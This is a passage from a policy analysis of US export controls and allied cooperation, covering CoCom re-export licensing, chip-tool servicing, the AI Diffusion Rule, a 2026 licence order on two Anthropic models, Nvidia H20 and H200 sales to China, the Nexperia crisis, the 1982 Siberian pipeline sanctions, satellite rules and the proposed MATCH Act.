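| Approved, submitted in 1977 | 36.7 days (11 requests) | 28.8 days (31 requests) |
| Rejected, withdrawn, or approved after submission before 1977 | 286.9 days (17 requests) | 108.6 days (17 requests) |

Ordinary approvals took about eight days longer with the licence. The long delays came in difficult cases, where American parts may have been one problem among several. Counting each ordinary approval five times, to correct for the sampling, lowers the averages to roughly 96 days with a licence and 37 without.

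Washington was also slow with requests that needed no licence. In the first half of 1977 it decided only 41 of 202 by the date the committee first discussed them, and another 31 within the two-week extension. In the five cases that American officials held up for more than 90 days, though, the requesting governments had left out information and took between 85 and 266 days to supply it. Some American officials suspected that other members were leaving the detailed checking to them.

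Such delays give firms a reason to buy elsewhere. GAO found that some companies were already looking for substitutes for American components or developing their own. American suppliers then lose sales, and Washington loses legal authority over the finished product.

Yet partners were angrier than the delays seem to explain. In every European and Asian country that the National Academies panel visited, officials and business people strongly opposed the re-export rules. The panel thought their feelings were out of proportion to the burden, partly because many foreign companies ignored the requirement. The rules offended partners by implying that Washington did not trust allied governments to enforce a list they had helped to write. American officials did distrust allied enforcement. According to GAO, they considered dropping some of these licences in 1973 and again after 1977, and the earlier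 proposal failed because they thought other members' controls were often less effective than their own.

West German officials also complained that Washington could refuse a re-export licence for passing political reasons. In July 1978 President Carter stopped the American firm Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed this in April 1979, but the contract eventually went to a French company. French officials criticised the refusal even though France profited from it, which suggests that they minded the unpredictability as well as the lost trade.

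### The American complaint about servicing

American companies have complained of unfair treatment for just as long. In 1979 the United States controlled 38 categories of industrial goods that CoCom did not, in addition to the 105 on the common list. American exporters lost those sales, while their competitors did not face the extra controls. Many executives also believed that foreign governments interpreted the common list loosely, and they often cited a French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland that American rules would have prevented. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* found most such charges anecdotal, but its comparison of national policies confirmed that West Germany, France, Britain and Japan had more liberal controls than the United States.

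According to the National Academies panel, when it was unclear whether the list covered a product, American firms tended to turn down the order or apply for a licence, while foreign firms were more likely to ship. American firms were more cautious about the same text because they had more to fear from their own government.

The current complaint is about maintenance. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, even where their governments would now forbid selling the machine. Both companies keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns. According to ChinaTalk, servicing brings in as much as 25 percent of a company's income.

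If fairness means equal rules, the American firms are plainly right to complain. They may also be losing more than maintenance fees, since a factory choosing its next machine has good reason to prefer a supplier whose engineers can stay to service it. Washington restricted its own firms first partly to show allies that it would share the cost, and it expected them to follow. After four years, the American firms can reasonably ask when the allies will do so.

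The burdens are harder to compare. ASML has lost sales in China of its most advanced machines, for which no American company makes a substitute. The large American toolmakers sold more in China in 2024 than before the controls. Partners can also reply that Washington chose its servicing ban without them, and that their laws do not treat advanced chipmaking as a reason to control services. The legal argument has weakened with time, because four years is long enough for a government to change its laws.

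The complaint also fits Japan better than the Netherlands, because Tokyo Electron's machines compete directly with American ones and ASML's lithography machines do not. The gap between Japanese and American controls therefore matters most for fairness to American firms, but the Dutch gap matters most for slowing Chinese chipmaking, because Chinese lithography is far behind what advanced production needs, while Chinese etching and deposition tools are already close.

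In either case, a ban might slow China less than its supporters hope. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the foreign machines would stop working within a year. But most of the engineers who maintain them are Chinese and could take jobs with the factories, and Chinese or unauthorised suppliers could provide some of the parts. The complaint about fairness would remain even if the ban did little to slow China, and it is one reason Congress is considering the MATCH Act.

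### Ranking partners in the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States had asked its partners to help restrict other countries, but in January 2025 the Biden administration restricted most of those partners too. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended controls on advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, covered the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model.

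According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from 18 close allies could buy as many chips as they wanted for use in those countries. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Every other country was in the middle tier and could import computing power equal to up to 49,901 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. Buyers there could also purchase up to 1,699 chips outside the cap, and companies that met strict security conditions could obtain more.

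The cap fixed total computing power, so it allowed fewer chips as each chip became more powerful. CSIS estimated that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,000 of its GB300s. A country at its limit would have fallen further behind the leaders each year even if the rule never changed.

BIS set the caps because Chinese buyers were obtaining chips through third countries, and a country with a limited supply would have less to spare for them. But it put Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in the middle tier along with Yemen, although the first four had vigorously supported American security policy since Russia invaded Ukraine. CSIS inferred that BIS had ranked countries partly by how well they could enforce controls on re-exports. That test is defensible, but a Polish minister would have struggled to present the result as anything but a demotion.

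Within the European Union, 10 members were in the top tier and 17 in the middle one. Hmaidi and Chang point out in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress* that this conflicted with the idea of a single market. A cloud company with customers in Austria would have had reason to build its data centre in Germany, where it needed no permit. They judged the quotas generous enough to make little difference at first, but reported bad feeling in many European capitals. As with re-export licences, partners resented their lower standing more than any immediate harm.

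The rule probably did little direct harm to cooperation on chipmaking tools, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were all in the top tier. It could have done indirect harm, since the Dutch government wanted the rest of the EU to support Dutch controls. A place in the top tier also did not permanently guarantee a country's standing. Six weeks earlier, BIS had left South Korea and Taiwan off its list of countries exempt from American licensing of chipmaking tools.

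The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that both industry and partner governments had protested, so it is hard to tell how much the partners' objections mattered. Nvidia and the large cloud companies also wanted the rule gone, and the new president had no attachment to his predecessor's policy. Still, the episode shows that Washington can drop a restriction on partners within months when American companies also oppose it.

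### The licence requirement for Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the American AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States as well as users abroad. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the United States had applied export controls to the chips that train AI models, but never to a model itself.

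The reported cause was a "jailbreak", a way to bypass the safeguards against helping users with cyberattacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) stresses that the government published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exception for allies. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access to the models without warning. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos.

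The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a security review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned to general use the next day with tighter safeguards. Mythos remained limited to approved American government bodies and participants in Project Glasswing, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

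For most of those 19 days, American users had lost the models too, so the burden happened to be nearly equal. But the order gave allied users far lower legal standing than Americans, putting a Dutch hospital in the same category as a Chinese intelligence agency. It did this while Washington was asking allied governments for help with chip controls. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026), a South Korean report of 17 June, ran under a headline about whether the United States saw its allies as enemies.

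President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that he sought a way to restore access through "trusted partners" at a meeting of G7 leaders and technology executives. The European Commission had to negotiate with the White House because Anthropic could not lawfully restore access itself. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency was among the users cut off.

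The anger crossed party lines, with French political rivals Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella and the Dutch politician Geert Wilders all calling for European control over AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Within a week, more than 100 senior cybersecurity experts, including Americans, had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the order.

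It is less clear that the order weakened cooperation on chips. Governments responded by seeking access and talking about building their own models, and neither response loosens controls on China. ChinaTalk argues that if allies did not break with Washington over Fable or over threats to annex Greenland, they are unlikely to do so over a few lines of export regulation.

That argument may hold for an open break, but partners can also hedge, which is slower and harder to see. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with American control of the Global Positioning System (GPS). The United States kept the ability to deny the civilian signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. For chip controls, the comparable step would be for European and Japanese firms to remove American parts from their machines, as some exporters in CoCom countries started to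 do with American components in the 1970s.

### The November 2026 rule on data centres

The latest restriction is the most closely connected to China, but it still treats partners unequally. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies above a threshold. Morrison Foerster puts that threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100 chips. Data centres linked closely enough to share work count as one. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

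BIS (2026) justified the rule as closing a gap in the controls on shipped chips. That reasonably describes the data-centre threshold, which applies to Japanese, Dutch and Malaysian operators on the same terms. It is a less complete description of the separate licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, which exempts buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre outside Kuala Lumpur without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor nearby has to apply for one.

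There is a security argument for the difference. Washington can investigate and punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one, and Chinese firms rent a great deal of capacity in Malaysia. In early 2025 CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027. But the exemption depends on where the buyer is headquartered, so a Malaysian company cannot qualify by keeping better records.

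The countries affected had little formal say in the rule. BIS made it effective on the day of publication and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, so a foreign government that had raised its concerns only with BIS would not have reached the officials responsible for it.

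## When the United States loosens its own controls

The United States has several times relaxed a control, or traded it away, while asking its partners to keep theirs. This can hurt a partner in two ways. American firms may resume selling a product that the partner's firms still have to withhold, and take customers from them. Or the United States may sell the target a substitute for what the partner is withholding, making the partner's restriction less effective.

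### Controls as signals in the Cold War

A government can use an export control to deny a rival some technology or to signal disapproval of its conduct. Denial works best if the control stays in place for as long as the technology matters. A control used as a signal has to be easy to lift, because the target has little reason to change its behaviour if the restriction will remain anyway. CoCom existed to deny technology, but American presidents also used controls as signals. Carter began requiring licences for oil and gas equipment in 1978, after Soviet courts had convicted prominent dissidents. Reagan stopped issuing those licences in December 1981, after Poland's government declared martial law. He lifted his sanctions on the equipment in November 1982, before martial law had ended.

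These changes were hard on suppliers, who might need years to fill an order for turbines or compressors. They also gave partners a reason to hesitate, because Washington could drop a protest that a European government had joined before it did.

The United States resumed its own grain sales to the Soviet Union while pressing European allies to limit their trade with Moscow. Carter's embargo over Afghanistan stopped the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain in January 1980 but honoured an agreement that guaranteed Moscow 8 million tonnes a year. Reagan had promised farmers that he would end the embargo, and he lifted it on 24 April 1981, with Soviet troops still in Afghanistan. Three months later, at a summit in Ottawa, he urged European leaders to give up their plan to buy Siberian gas through a new pipeline. When he restricted exports of oil and gas equipment over Poland that December, he did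 not restrict existing grain sales. In July 1982 he offered to extend the grain agreement for another year.

American officials argued that the two policies were consistent. The Soviet Union had to spend scarce foreign currency on grain, but gas exports would earn it foreign currency for decades. Europeans understood the logic, but they also saw that American farmers were keeping their Soviet customer while European engineering firms were supposed to lose theirs.

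Lifting the grain embargo probably did not change what Europe did about the gas. West Germany and France had begun negotiating for it before Reagan took office, and after the oil shocks of the 1970s they wanted an alternative to Middle Eastern energy. The embargo was also failing by 1981, as other exporters filled the gap. Still, Lisa Martin found in her research on sanctions that partners cooperate more when the leading state itself bears visible costs, and Reagan had just removed the most visible one.

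### Nvidia's H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, the chip it had designed to stay within the 2023 limits. By mid-July officials planned to allow sales in exchange for China easing its restrictions on certain rare earths, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks*. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that the H20 was not a state-of-the-art chip. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from the resumed sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308.

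In December 2025 President Trump went further and said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, which is several times as powerful as the H20. This time the government's share was 25 percent. According to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026), Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, told congressional investigators on 1 December that Trump had first asked for 50 percent. Huang had suggested 15 percent and then accepted 25.

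The US government takes its share of H200 sales through a 25 percent tariff, which it charges when the chips enter the United States on their way from TSMC in Taiwan to China. The chips may take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Huang also said that Nvidia had never previously paid the government a fee or a percentage of revenue, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). The 15 percent deal on the H20 therefore seems to have raised nothing from Nvidia.

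Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected to the H20 deal, saying that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". A fee does not reduce the military risk a chip poses, so it was no reason to accept a serious risk. If the risk was slight, a partner could fairly ask why Washington had imposed the ban.

The Commerce Department went on to license nearly 580,000 H200s, as a House committee disclosed in November 2026. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the American defence department counts as Chinese military companies. Far fewer chips reached them, mainly because Beijing held up imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In July 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that "very few" had gone to China. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs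 finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the companies had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia also wrote down $400 million of excess H200 stock in August.

Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had stopped. She did not explain why or say whether they would resume.

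At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, or about 14 percent of the number licensed. A 25 percent charge on that amount would raise about $600 million. AsiaOne also reports that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. At the same price they would be worth $18 billion, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of them as sales in that quarter.

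The number licensed is more useful than the number delivered for judging American reliability, because Washington was willing to allow the export of all 580,000 and Beijing held back most of them. The number delivered matters most for judging what China gained.

The United States relaxed some controls in 2026 but kept or tightened others. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits, and the rule of 19 November restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster note that the rule also made it harder for chip factories and packaging firms to show that chips from designers without American approval fall outside the controls. Companies in Taiwan and South Korea will have to do much of that extra work.

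### The subsidiaries rule and Nexperia

On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on each company on its Entity List to any firm that company owned by half or more. Until then, a listed company could often keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary.

It covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple, cheap chips used in car airbags, lights and power systems. BIS had put Nexperia's owner, the Chinese technology group Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) traces what followed.

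Dutch officials knew the rule was coming. By the end of September, their government had used Cold War emergency powers to take control of Nexperia's Dutch operations. In early October, Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, lost his post, and an independent administrator took over Wingtech's voting rights. The government denied responding to American pressure, but according to court documents, Dutch officials had told Nexperia that it might get an exemption from the American restrictions if it removed Zhang.

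China's commerce ministry then blocked exports of Nexperia's products from China, and the authorities told the company's Chinese staff to ignore orders from the Netherlands. More than 70 percent of Nexperia's chips are assembled, tested or packaged in China, so European carmakers soon ran short. They could not easily switch suppliers, because car chips must meet very high reliability standards. By late October Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that factories might close.

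Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce in their trade war. The United States reduced tariffs and suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. China paused its rare-earth controls and promised to curb the chemicals that go into fentanyl. On 1 November Beijing said it would ease the block on Nexperia, and the Dutch government later gave up control of the company as a gesture of goodwill. Carmakers did not work around the shortage until January 2026.

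If the Dutch government intervened partly to win Nexperia an exemption, it suffered serious consequences for something that Washington gave every such company about six weeks later. But the government also said it was worried about how Zhang was running the company, so it might have intervened even without the American rule. Tan treats the crisis as a failure to coordinate with allies, and the sequence of events supports that view. It is weaker evidence that loosening the controls caused the harm, because the carmakers' shortage began while the Affiliates Rule was in force, and the deal that suspended the rule also helped to end China's block.

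The speed of the reversal left the Netherlands with a problem Washington did not have. BIS can suspend a regulation by publishing a notice, but Nexperia was still split from its Chinese operations more than a year later. TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026) reported in November that Nexperia's interim head, Stefan Tilger, had not given up on reuniting the company.

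Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese halves had meanwhile adapted to operating separately. The Chinese arm restarted the Dongguan plant that had handled about 70 percent of the company's shipments and looked for new sources of wafers, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The Dutch side is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, alleging that they set up a competing supply chain, according to Li (2026), *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*. In mid-November an Amsterdam court placed new limits on Wingtech's dealings with the company.

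The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A European company with a Chinese owner on the Entity List therefore does not know whether American restrictions will apply to it in mid-January, and its government does not know whether to prepare for another Chinese export block.

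### Did partners trust Washington less?

American officials had been citing national security when they asked the Dutch and Japanese to match US controls. In July 2025, the week officials announced the H20 reversal, Divyansh Kaushik, an analyst at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, said he doubted that this argument would keep working when "tomorrow we may decide to sell to China" for a better trade deal.

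Tan argued in January 2026 that partners would eventually stop cooperating because Washington was letting China buy the H200. TSMC needs ASML's EUV machines to make that chip, and the Netherlands had given up selling those machines to China.

Kaushik and Tan were both making forecasts from American policy circles, and neither quoted a partner-government official who planned to cooperate less. If they were right, partner governments should by now have withdrawn controls, stopped adopting new ones, or cited the Nvidia sales when refusing American requests.

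Neither the Netherlands nor Japan appears to have withdrawn a control on chipmaking tools. When part of the Dutch list moved to the European Union's in November 2025, the Dutch government had a convenient opportunity to drop the rest, but it kept most of it. This is weak evidence of continued trust, because dropping the Dutch control on the older immersion machines would have brought back American licensing for some sales.

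A freeze on new controls by partners would be harder to recognise. For about a year after the truce, Washington held back new controls that might affect China, so partners had few new American rules to match. A Dutch or Japanese government that added nothing then may have been following the American pause rather than protesting against the H200 decision. Both governments have also resisted a ban on servicing machines in China, but they had not matched the American ban before the H20 reversal either.

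Dutch officials' responses in 2026 to the MATCH Act, the pending bill on matching American tool controls, suggest a different grievance. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma seemed mainly irritated after talks in Washington in June, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that in November the government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners.

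Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it". According to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), he opposed the bill on grounds of sovereignty, economic interest and security. None of these objections depended on Washington's licensing of the H200. In early December the Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress, warning that the MATCH Act could damage the technological advantage it was supposed to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

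The Nvidia sales may still have affected Dutch thinking. A minister who wants relief for ASML has little to gain from accusing the American president of hypocrisy, and the president could respond by stopping the chip sales without offering ASML anything.

Japan and South Korea do not appear to have publicly objected to the sales either. South Korea had no chip controls of its own to withdraw, and its memory makers benefit when Nvidia sells more AI chips, as does TSMC in Taiwan. South Korea and Taiwan therefore have less reason than the Netherlands or Japan to object when Washington relaxes its chip controls.

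South Korea had a better reason to complain about its own treatment. In late August 2025, a few weeks after the revenue deal on the H20, BIS announced that it would end Samsung's and SK Hynix's waivers for their Chinese factories. It later replaced the waivers with one-year permissions. Washington was giving American chip designers more access to China while making Korean manufacturers' access less secure. Even so, Seoul sought to negotiate rather than retaliate.

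The break that Kaushik and Tan predicted has not come. A slower loss of trust is harder to rule out, because a partner can offer less the next time Washington asks for something without citing lost trust as the reason.

### Selling chips while withholding machines

One can also defend the American position as a single policy. A chip supplies computing power for a few years before it becomes outdated, and the buyer cannot use it to make more chips, whereas a chipmaking machine can run for decades and helps the buyer build an industry.

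Suppose a set of machines could make 100,000 advanced chips a year for ten years, or a million in all. The 580,000 licensed H200s are a little over half that number, and Washington could stop the sales after any shipment. A government that mainly wants to keep China from building its own chip industry might sensibly sell the chips and withhold the machines. But the machines would take almost six years to make 580,000 chips, so selling the chips is the larger concession for a government worried about the AI that China can train in the next two or three years.

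The Dutch government controls exports partly to keep Dutch technology out of foreign weapons. H200 sales to China weaken that reason, since China can obtain some of the computing power anyway. The case for protecting the Dutch technological lead is as strong as before, because the sales don't help a Chinese company copy an ASML machine.

The sales also did not give American toolmakers an advantage over partners' firms. The American tool controls of October 2022 remain in force, so Applied Materials and Lam Research have not recovered customers that Tokyo Electron has to refuse. If Washington licensed their sales while expecting Tokyo to keep its controls, Japanese companies would lose orders directly, and Tokyo would have a much stronger reason to withdraw them.

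Supporters of the H200 sales also argue that Chinese companies that rely on Nvidia will buy less from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Beijing's decision to restrict imports suggests that it sees the same danger. But this argument is awkward for American diplomats, because ASML could make it about its older lithography machines. A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has less reason to help SMEE, the Chinese lithography company, improve its machines. Washington would have to explain why dependence on Nvidia restrains China when dependence on ASML does not. One partial answer is that chips have a shorter life than lithography machines, although ASML's machines also need spare parts and servicing that a government could cut off.

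### What partners can learn from American reversals

Loosening is also evidence against the idea that controls can only tighten. In 2025 alone, Washington abandoned one major set of controls, suspended another and allowed sales of three chips it had previously barred.

| Relaxation | Who stood to gain | What the US government obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Grain embargo lifted, April 1981 | American farmers | Nothing from Moscow |
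| AI Diffusion Rule dropped, May 2025 | American chip sellers and foreign buyers | Nothing in exchange |
| H20 and MI308 sales allowed, July and August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD | Easier access to rare earths; a promised 15% of revenue |
| Affiliates Rule suspended, November 2025 | Subsidiaries of listed companies and their suppliers worldwide | A pause in rare-earth controls; action on fentanyl chemicals |
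| H200 sales allowed, December 2025 | Nvidia | 25% of the proceeds |

These decisions should reassure a partner that fears the American list will only grow, but they are less reassuring about the partner's own freedom. American sellers stood to gain from every decision, and none let ASML or Tokyo Electron resume sales of a machine that their own governments restrict. Partners' firms also benefited when Washington dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and suspended the Affiliates Rule, but the suspension depended on a bargain between Washington and Beijing and will last only as long as the two keep renewing it.

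Using controls this way has some merit, because a government that can offer to lift a restriction has something to trade. European and Japanese manufacturers also need Chinese rare earths, and they gained from a pause that their own governments might not have been able to obtain.

Beijing may learn to expect concessions when it retaliates. It announced sweeping rare-earth controls in October 2025, and by November the United States had suspended the Affiliates Rule. Smaller countries are easier targets than the United States because they have less to threaten in return. Suppose Chinese retaliation would cost a partner 10, and the partner sees a 10 percent chance of retaliation if it adopts a new control. The expected cost is 1. If the American concession raises that chance to 30 percent, the expected cost rises to 3, and the partner will reject any control that was previously worth less than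 2 to it on net. This can happen even if the partner trusts Washington as much as before.

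## Forcing partners to comply through American law

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) already puts many foreign-made machines under American law, and the MATCH Act would extend that reach. If ASML has to obey Washington whatever the Dutch government decides, it matters much less whether that government is willing or what it fears Washington will ask for next. This is a challenge to the ratchet argument, which depends on Washington needing its partners' consent.

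The United States has tried to force its partners to comply before, with mixed results. In 1982 it ordered European companies to stop supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, then dropped the order within five months. In 1999 it put strict rules on foreign satellites that contained American parts. It kept those rules for about fifteen years, but a French manufacturer responded by building satellites without American parts.

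### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The pipeline was to carry gas about 4,500 kilometres from western Siberia to the Soviet border, and on to customers in Western Europe. West German, French, Italian and British companies had contracts to supply the project, and European banks were lending Moscow much of the money. The turbines that moved the gas were an American design, which John Brown in Britain, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and Nuovo Pignone in Italy built around rotors from General Electric (GE).

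GE could no longer ship rotors after December 1981, when President Reagan stopped licensing oil and gas equipment in response to martial law in Poland. The European companies' only other possible source was the French firm Alsthom-Atlantique, which made the same rotors under a GE licence. On 18 June 1982 Reagan closed that route too by extending the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology under licence, including those that had signed their contracts before any ban existed. Less than two weeks earlier, European leaders had met him at Versailles and thought they had settled the quarrel over trade with Moscow.

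The European Community protested that the order broke international law, and its members told their companies to deliver. Britain used a 1980 law against such foreign claims to forbid four companies from complying. France formally ordered Dresser-France, the subsidiary of an American company, to hand over compressors it had already built. Italy and West Germany said that existing contracts stood, though West Germany only encouraged its companies to deliver and did not order them to.

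Dresser-France could not obey both governments. It shipped the compressors in late August, and Washington immediately cut it off from all American goods and technology. Over the following weeks Washington penalised John Brown, Nuovo Pignone and AEG-Kanis too, but limited those penalties to oil and gas equipment and reduced Dresser-France's penalty to match. A complete ban could have ruined firms whose other business was unrelated to Siberia, and American officials evidently did not want to do that to companies in allied countries.

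In September 1982 a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver seismic instruments meant for the Soviet Union. The court held that the United States had no right under international law to regulate a Dutch company's exports from Dutch soil.

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November. He said the allies had agreed to work on tighter rules for strategic goods, credit and energy, but France denied the same day that it was party to any agreement. The pipeline was delivering gas to Western Europe by 1984. Washington did use negotiation, rather than sanctions, to get members of the International Energy Agency to agree in May 1983 to avoid undue dependence on any one gas supplier.

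The sanctions had also cost American companies business. Caterpillar, for example, lost a Soviet order for pipelaying machines to Komatsu of Japan. By the autumn, allies were defying the president's ban and many American exporters wanted him to drop it.

### Satellites without American parts

The satellite rules grew out of an accident in February 1996, when a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after launch and American engineers helped investigate. Congress concluded that such help had improved Chinese missiles. It moved commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's dual-use list to the State Department's weapons list, effective March 1999.

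The State Department's rules had no de minimis threshold, so a satellite with even one listed American component needed American permission, and Washington would not allow such satellites to fly on Chinese rockets. Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, therefore developed a satellite model that it advertised as free of these parts. A Chinese rocket launched one satellite of this type, Chinasat 6B, in 2007.

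Critics of the rules often cite the fall in the American share of world satellite-making revenue from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, but the rules cannot be responsible for all of it. The comparison starts in an unusually good year, when American companies were building the large Iridium and Globalstar fleets of telephone satellites. Demand collapsed after the telecommunications boom ended in 2000. A large satellite takes two or three years to build, so much of the revenue for 1999 and 2000 came from orders placed before the rules changed.

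Satellite orders are also few enough that the American share can swing widely from year to year. If the world orders 20 large commercial satellites in a year, five orders going to Europe instead of the United States would lower the American share by 25 percentage points. The fall in that share is consistent with serious damage from the rules, but it doesn't measure that damage. The Alcatel model is better evidence, because a manufacturer would hardly pay to redesign a satellite and advertise the absence of American parts unless some customers cared.

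The redesign was less complete than it seemed. In 2013 the American electronics firm Aeroflex settled charges that it had exported controlled parts without the proper licences. Some of its parts had gone into the supposedly unrestricted satellites, and Thales Alenia Space stopped selling them. By then Congress had decided to relax the rules, and in 2014 most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list, but the ban on selling them to China or launching them there remained.

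The two measures failed in different ways. European governments defeated the pipeline order openly and within months. No government defied the satellite rules, but the rules gave companies a lasting reason to avoid American suppliers.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April 2026, with cosponsors from both parties. The original text applies to "allied supplier countries", meaning friendly countries that produce the chipmaking equipment it covers. That equipment includes components, so Germany would probably count, along with the Netherlands and Japan.

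American officials would have 60 days to list the equipment and the Chinese factories concerned. Meanwhile they would ask each supplier country to adopt matching controls. After 150 days they would have to certify to Congress that every supplier country had done so, or name those that had not. They would then have to put the equipment from the named countries under American law. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a partner was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls.

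A partner would therefore have 240 days at most. The Dutch rule of September 2023 took effect almost eleven months after the American rules it followed, so it would have missed even the extended deadline. But the Dutch government spent nearly four of those months deciding whether to join, and its 2025 list took effect only four months after the American rules of December 2024. A 150-day deadline is workable for a government that already agrees with Washington, but it leaves little time to persuade one that does not.

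The bill would go well beyond present Dutch policy. It covers every immersion DUV machine, however precise, as well as certain etching and deposition tools. The Dutch government already requires licences for the main immersion models but decides case by case. The bill would require it to follow a policy of denial for customers anywhere in China, including factories that make only ordinary chips. The bill exempts existing factories in China owned by companies based elsewhere, such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

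A second set of restrictions applies to particular Chinese facilities, including factories that make advanced chips and any facility owned by Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Hua Hong, or a Chinese toolmaker. It also covers facilities of companies that have a joint venture or research agreement with one of those firms. The text applies to any facility that "is or ever has been" under such ownership, so a factory would stay restricted even after Huawei sold it.

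The bill would bar foreign suppliers from servicing machines at those facilities. It defines servicing as installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, in person or remotely. Officials would have to apply a policy of denial to all of it. ChinaTalk expects this part of the bill to have the largest effect.

Companies could do little to escape the bill by changing suppliers. It covers any foreign product with more than zero percent controlled American content, and any product containing a chip presumably made with American-derived tools. Under the ordinary 25 percent threshold, the maker of a $10 million machine with $3 million of controlled American parts could leave American jurisdiction by replacing $500,000 of those parts, if no other rule applied. Under the bill, it would have to replace all $3 million and also get its chips from a factory without American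 equipment.

This makes a small redesign pointless and a complete one very expensive. A company that completed the full redesign would no longer need American suppliers, whereas under the 25 percent rule it might keep buying most of the same parts from them.

### Who could loosen the controls

A partner that adopts all the required controls can get its licensing authority back, but only at Washington's discretion. Under the bill, American officials "may" end or modify their own controls on that country's exports. If they conclude that the partner has since weakened its controls in any material way, they "shall" restore the American ones within 60 days.

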